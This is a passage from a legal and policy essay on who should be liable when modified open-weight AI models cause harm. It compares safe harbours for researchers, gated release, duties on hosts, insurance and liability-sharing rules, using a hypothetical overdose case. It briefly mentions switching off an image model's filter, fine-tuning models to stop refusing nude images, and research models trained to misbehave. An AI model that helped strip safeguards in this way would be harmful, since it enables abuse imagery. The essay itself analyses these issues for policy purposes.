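Gomes makes the strongest argument that deterrence can backfire, which is that it can push activity into unmonitored channels. His evidence comes mainly from smuggled AI chips and from companies whose staff use forbidden chatbots. In one survey he cites, 69% of 302 security leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using such chatbots. This makes it plausible that abusers would move to unmonitored channels, because they have a strong motive to do so. The argument is less persuasive for researchers, who need to publish under their own names and are more likely to drop a topic than to work on it in secret.

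### Remedies compared

The main proposals protect researchers from different people, so none of them can replace the others:

| Threat to the researcher | Safe harbour | Gated release | Hub policy for research models | Legal defence fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company bans or sues them for testing its service | Helps, if that company has promised | No effect | No effect | Pays for lawyers |
| A hub removes their research model | No effect | Makes removal less likely | Helps most | Little use |
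| A regulator treats their upload as placing on the market | No effect | Strengthens the research exclusion | Little effect | May pay for lawyers |
| Police investigate images from a test | No effect on prosecutors | No effect | No effect | May pay for lawyers |
| An injured person sues over the model | No effect | Puts fewer people at risk | Helps to show care | Unlikely to pay damages |

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Security researchers have had such promises for years. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a version for AI research in January. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the new version is meant to cover AI safety and unintended outputs as well as security.

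Such promises are easy to make, and they deal directly with the problem in the 2024 letter, but they bind only the company that makes them. GitHub tells researchers that its promise cannot bind any third party. A prosecutor, or a woman whose photograph turns up in a test, can ignore it. Companies have also been slow to act voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists notes that leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and that few had done so almost a year later. For open-weight models, the equivalent would be a licence clause that lets people weaken a model's safeguards for research, as long as they don't distribute the result.

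Gated release is the most useful step for people who publish risky research models. The model's page stays public, but the uploader approves each person who asks for the files. Hugging Face already offers this, so a university could use it immediately. Giving a model to a named research group is also closer than a public upload to the direct supply that Article 2(6) covers. The uploader should use applicants' details only for vetting.

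When a model is gated, students and independent researchers without a university address may wait weeks for access or get no reply, and one approved person can still leak the files. Casper and colleagues are interested in staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. For a model trained to misbehave, it may be sensible to keep the weights gated permanently.

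Hubs could reduce the remaining risk with a standard label for research models that states the known fault and warns against building on the model. They could show the label on every declared derivative. Merging programs could block labelled models unless the user confirms the choice, which would have stopped Ben from using a faulty parent model by accident. Uploaders can leave out a parent's name, so the label would mainly protect careful people from honest mistakes. Hugging Face has helped develop Longpre and colleagues' reporting system, which lets a researcher send one report to several companies and databases, but somebody must find a fault before anyone can report it.

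Legal defence funds are a last resort for researchers. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, started in 2023 with support from Google, helps pay for lawyers when someone faces legal threats over good-faith security research. An audit for dangerous medical answers might not qualify, and the fund would not pay an injured person's damages. It is most useful when a company brings a weak claim to frighten a researcher who can't afford to defend against it.

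In the EU, a clear statement from the Commission would probably help researchers more than any of these. Wernick and Meding want it to explain when academic publication triggers the AI Act and whether a research-only disclaimer has legal effect. They also propose giving universities the allowances that small companies get, without letting companies use the research rules to avoid their duties. The Commission has acknowledged requests for guidance on both exclusions, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but those requests focus on areas such as pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance written for those areas may not cover researchers who want to publish a model designed to misbehave.

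## Ways of dividing responsibility compared

Researchers and volunteers can learn from guidance how the present rules apply to them, but not whether those rules hold the right people responsible. Mozilla (2025) calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility AI's "problem of many hands" in its introduction to a report it commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila. After the overdose, the lab, Ana, Ben, Chloe and the Hub can each say that somebody else is responsible.

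### Six tests

To judge a division of responsibility, it helps to ask who controlled the risk, who knew or could have known about it, who profits from the model, who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, who can pay compensation, and whom the injured person can find.

Writers on AI liability give these tests different weight. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) says courts should consider each party's expertise, where safety measures are most efficient, and how much each party contributed to the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants providers to bear more of the liability, mainly because a provider knows how it tested a system and what data it used, while the company operating the system may never find out.

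Whether people can pay damages affects how much they do to prevent harm, as well as whether victims are compensated. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that people who cannot pay damages in full ignore any liability beyond their assets. Suppose a 50-euro test would remove a one-in-1,000 chance that Ben's merge leads to a 100,000-euro award. The test saves 100 euros on average, so it is worth doing. But if Ben owns only 2,000 euros, that is the most he can lose, so the test saves him only two euros on average and he has no financial reason to run it.

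### Making the base developer answer for derivatives

The case for holding the lab responsible is that it can act once, before anyone downloads the model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that a rule on the lab binds one company instead of a thousand later ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier developers, reports growing agreement among scholars, with a range of caveats, that developers can avoid losses more cheaply than users or operators. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied a version of this idea to the largest models.

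Kamachee and colleagues support the idea with the history of two image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 after filtering sexual images out of its training data. It kept the model on its own servers, where it could block prompts and suspend users. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a substantial amount of sexual material. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its filter, and its derivatives became effective tools for abuse. The comparison cannot separate the effects of filtering and keeping a model closed, because OpenAI did both with DALL-E 2.

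They argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, omits sufficient safeguards afterwards, and then publishes the weights. A similar rule for image models would hold a careless lab responsible in the undressing example. It would give no reason to blame the lab for the overdose, because the lab could not have tested the unnamed model that Ben mixed in. A broader rule that made labs liable for everything built on their models might also lead them to stop publishing weights, as critics of SB 1047 warned.

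### Making each person answer for their own change

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which everyone in the chain does part of the testing. The lab tests its unmodified model on standard benchmarks and documents the results. A modifier repeats those tests on the changed model, adds tests for its intended use, and examines the differences.

If the original model doesn't produce the harmful output in this comparison, or does so in too few cases to be statistically significant, only the modifier is liable. Otherwise, the original model's developer is liable. If the original model and the modification both contributed to the harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the developer or the modifier.

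On the invented figures, most of the responsibility goes to Ben, whose merge raised the rate of dangerous answers from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100. Whether the lab is held responsible depends on how many times the question is repeated. One dangerous answer in 100 tries is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%, so a court would need many more tries, and a cut-off rate, before it could decide whether the lab's model was at fault.

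The comparison also needs a copy of the earlier model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models and a second registry of the main features of modified ones. A base developer that had deposited no copy would have to prove that its model was not to blame. This presumption would require new legislation. The scheme would help most with closed models, since anyone can already download the original of an open-weight model. In the overdose case, the missing evidence is Ben's unnamed parent model, and the presumption would not apply to him. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) goes further, proposing that regulators require critical information to be passed along the whole chain.

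Federated compliance is fair to Chloe, who would answer for the small increase that quantization caused. It is much less useful to the injured user, whose main claim would be against Ben.

### Thresholds and rules for modifiers

Thresholds limit how many modifiers have these duties. Williams and colleagues say a threshold criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad. Compute and cost are easy to measure but are poor proxies for risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring behaviour, which is a better proxy but harder to check in advance.

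Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with a judgement about risk. Anyone who exceeded the European Commission's one-third threshold would become a provider. Anyone below it would also become one if a "consequence scan", a structured look at how a change could fail and whom it could hurt, revealed a major new risk.

They also suggest lighter duties than the AI Act now puts on providers. Someone who made a substantial change would evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. Someone who made a minor one would write an internal analysis and keep records. This would suit the overdose case better than the present duties, which are mostly about data. But their list of modifications leaves out merging and quantization, and a scan depends on what the person doing it knows. Ben may not know what his second parent model learned, and could in good faith find no major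 risk.

Williams and colleagues compare rules that bind modifiers directly with rules that work through the base developer. Under direct rules, Ben might have to register, test his merge and report incidents, and a regulator could act against him. But many of the thousands of people like him would ignore the rules or stop publishing.

Under indirect rules, the lab might have to vet modifiers, forbid dangerous changes, monitor what people do and withdraw access from those who break the terms. That can work when people fine-tune a model on the lab's own servers. Williams and colleagues accept that many such duties would be impractical for open models, because the lab has no access to a file on Ben's computer. A lab could also get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the lab itself may not do.

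An open-weight lab could still test likely modifications before release and leave a safety margin. Suppose a regulator allowed up to five dangerous answers in 100. The lab's model gives one and the worst of its trial fine-tunes gives three, so the lab may publish. Ben's merge would still give 12. The lab's tests would have missed this because none of them included his second parent model.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now and a duty on base developers to take modifications into account. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modified models caused enough harm. Those rules would cover anyone who changes an already regulated model and either knowingly alters its safeguards significantly or has other reason to believe the risk may be unacceptable. That person would have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it.

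This would cover a person who trained an image model to stop refusing to make nude pictures. It would not cover Ben until somebody wrote to him about the doses, which seems about right for a hobbyist. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". The 2026 audits of undressing tools make the case for direct rules on sexual images much stronger, but they provide no evidence about text models like Ben's.

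### Duties of care on hosts and operators

Hacker and Holweg want AI hosting services to have duties like those in the Digital Services Act, including some content moderation and a way to flag harm. They also cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew that its autocomplete was suggesting defamatory words. They think the same principle applies to language models. If courts extended it to dangerous advice, the Hub would have to correct its own chat box after a nurse warned it about a wrong dose, even though a wrong dose is not illegal content.

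The "failure to prevent" offence that Shultz and colleagues favour would put more pressure on hosts. Under Britain's bribery law, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to benefit its business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Reformers like this approach because a court examines the company's precautions instead of asking what it knew about each act. It fits hosts awkwardly, because users don't act for a host when they upload adapters. Shultz and colleagues would also place duties on domain registrars, which authorities can find more easily than the anonymous or offshore operators of many abusive sites.

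Strict duties on one hub may just move files to another, as Civitai's ban did. A duty of care therefore works best for services that a hub runs itself, because people who copy a file elsewhere cannot use the hub's processors.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, would let the injured person sue a single defendant, the operator, defined as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The operator would be strictly liable and could then recover money from others in the chain. Bertolini (2020) also favoured a single entry point for litigation. The injured person would not have to work out whether merging or quantization caused the error. However, the 2025 proposal covers only high-risk systems, so the Hub's general chatbot would probably fall outside it. When a hobbyist runs a free demo, there may be nobody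 who benefits economically, and so no operator to sue.

Bertolini also says there is no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety, whereas safety regulation and reputation do. If that is right, lawmakers should judge liability rules mainly by whether victims get paid, and leave prevention largely to regulators. Shavell's argument implies that liability can still influence a defendant with enough to lose, such as the Hub.

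### Stewards, insurance and a fund

Lawmakers could also adapt the steward role in the Cyber Resilience Act to model communities. Ben and other volunteers would register an association that published a testing policy, kept old versions of their models, received complaints and passed serious ones to the authorities. The injured user would have an address to write to, and the investigator might find Ben's recipe file at the association. But the people who most need supervision would not join, and the user would get no extra money unless the association also accepted liability.

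*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI liability insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to ones that require particular safety measures and reward them with lower premiums. To make that change, insurers need to know how often harm happens and how much it costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, which is reassuring for the Hub.

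Compulsory insurance does little for a volunteer like Ben. If a single free model carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a 100,000-euro award against him, an insurer would have to charge him 100 euros to cover the expected payout alone. An anonymous uploader could hardly buy a policy at all. Compulsory insurance would therefore work for companies but would amount to a ban on much volunteer work. A hub or an association could instead buy one policy for all its members.

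A compensation fund would pay injured people when nobody else can. EU countries have bodies that compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and the United States pays for vaccine injuries from a tax on each dose. Free models have no sale to tax, so the money for AI injuries would have to come from businesses that earn from models. If the fund paid 20 awards of 100,000 euros a year and those businesses had a combined annual revenue of one billion euros, the levy would be 0.2% of their revenue.

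Claims to a compensation fund would be hard to check. If an overdose is blamed on a model running on someone's own laptop, the only record of the conversation may be on that laptop, and its owner could have edited it. A fund would also weaken the incentive to be careful unless it could recover its payments from anyone at fault.

### The proposals scored

The table applies each proposal to the overdose, assuming the Hub attached its own chat box to Chloe's page. "Yes" means the person who would be mainly responsible meets the test.

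| Proposal | Who mainly answers | Controlled the risk | Could have known | Profits | Cheapest to prevent | Can pay | Easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer answers for derivatives | The lab | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each person answers for their own change | Ben | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Compute or cost threshold | The lab, for its own model | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
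| Behavioural threshold or direct rules for modifiers | Ben | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Duty of care on hosts | The Hub | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steward for a model community | The association | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Insurance or a fund | The insurer or fund | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The Hub scores well because it ran the model. It could put one medical filter in front of all its chat boxes, which would take far less work than having every volunteer test every model. If the user had downloaded Ben's merge and run it at home, the Hub could only have deleted the file or added a warning.

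### An anonymous merger and a wealthy hub

Suppose that the Hub only stored Ben's merge, that Ben is untraceable and has no savings, and that the Hub is profitable and showed the file to 100,000 people. Ben's control over the mixture is a reason to hold him responsible, while the Hub's profit, its ability to pay and the ease of finding it are reasons to hold the Hub responsible.

The Hub should be responsible only if there is something it should have done differently. Being rich and easy to find is not enough, or a postal service would have to pay for every anonymous threat it delivered. The Hub could not reasonably have tested all 3.2 million models for dangerous doses, which would cost 160 million euros at 50 euros each. Testing the 10,000 most downloaded would cost 500,000 euros, which a large hub could afford. The Hub could also have acted on complaints. If it ignored three warnings about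 Ben's merge, it is fair to make it pay for injuries that happened afterwards.

Lawmakers could also let the Hub choose between checking uploaders' identities and accepting liability for those nobody can trace. The Product Liability Directive already does something similar for some online marketplaces. This would protect victims, but it would push every pseudonymous volunteer to hand over identity documents, though the great majority publish models that hurt nobody. The rule seems more reasonable for popular models than for all uploads.

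### Who pays a 100,000-euro award

Suppose instead that the overdose came from the Hub's own chat box and that the user wins 100,000 euros. The court puts 50% of the responsibility on Ben for the merge, 30% on the Hub for running the merged model without a filter, and 20% on Chloe. Ben cannot be found, Chloe has 5,000 euros, and the Hub can pay any amount.

Under shared liability (joint and several liability), each defendant owes the user the whole sum. The user collects 100,000 euros from the Hub, which then claims the others' shares from them (recourse). It gets 5,000 euros from Chloe and nothing from Ben. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only their own share, so the user gets 30,000 euros from the Hub and whatever Chloe has. The capped rule used here, one of many possible forms, is shared liability with a limit of 50,000 euros per defendant.

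| Rule | User recovers | Hub bears | Chloe bears | Ben bears | User's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportionate | 35,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 65,000 |
| Capped at 50,000 each | 55,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

If the user could find all three defendants and all of them could pay, the user would recover everything under every rule, and Ben would bear 50,000 euros, the Hub 30,000 and Chloe 20,000. The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the share of a defendant who is missing or cannot pay.

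Some laws take a middle course. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole award only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, so the Hub would owe 30,000 euros. Under German law, solvent defendants divide a missing one's share between them. If Chloe had enough money, she and the Hub would split Ben's 50,000 euros in proportion to their own shares, so she would pay 40,000 in total and the Hub 60,000.

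The Hub can object that shared liability makes it bear 95% of the cost when it was 30% responsible. But the Hub decided to run Ben's work under its own name and could have insured itself, while the user had no part in choosing him. That is a good reason to prefer shared liability for companies that run models.

This reason for applying the rule is much weaker for volunteers. Capping unpaid individuals' liability at 5,000 euros would protect Ben if he were traceable and owned a flat. The user would lose nothing as long as a solvent business also owed the full sum. If the user had run Ben's merge at home, with no business involved, the cap would leave 95,000 euros for a fund to pay.

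Recourse also needs limits. For discrimination claims, Hacker and Holweg would let a modifier who has paid the victim recover the full amount from the base developer if the original model produced the same discriminatory output. In the overdose case, that rule could make the lab pay all 100,000 euros because its model gave the dangerous dose once in 100 tries, even though merging and quantization caused most of the dangerous answers. Dividing the cost by each party's contribution to the harm suits a long chain better.

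### Whether responsibility should follow control

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of its conduct. Whoever controls a layer would be liable when it fails.

Taken literally, the principle gives strange results for open weights. Once Ben's merge is on a user's laptop, the user controls the file, the program and the question, and so would be responsible for their own overdose. A lab could also escape liability by publishing its weights and permanently giving up control, while a lab that kept its model on its own servers would stay responsible for it.

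The principle makes more sense if it means the control each person had when they made their choices. The lab controlled the training data and the decision to publish. Ben controlled the mixture, the testing and the wording of his page, and he can still change the page or delete the file. Suppose 10,000 people download his merge, and the nurse's warning arrives after the first 6,000. For every copy, a court should ask what Ben knew or should have checked before he uploaded the file. For the last 4,000, it should also ask why he left the file up. A volunteer could then avoid liability for later downloads by responding to complaints, and he wouldn't be punished for failing to recall files he cannot reach.

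Hacker and Holweg take a similar position on base developers. They would generally not hold a lab liable for problems that arise only from how others use its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations.

Gomes would restore some control through chips that can verify what they are running and limit unapproved training. He recognises that older hardware is an obstacle. The proposal would not work for a model the size of Ben's, because an ordinary laptop can already run Chloe's compressed version.

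A simpler measure would be a recall notice. Programs that load models could check the hub for warnings about a file, and the hub could email people who had downloaded it while logged in. The notice would not delete existing copies, but it would reach many people who might otherwise trust a wrong dose from the model. It would not help against an adapter made to undress people in photos, because the people who download one want it to keep working.
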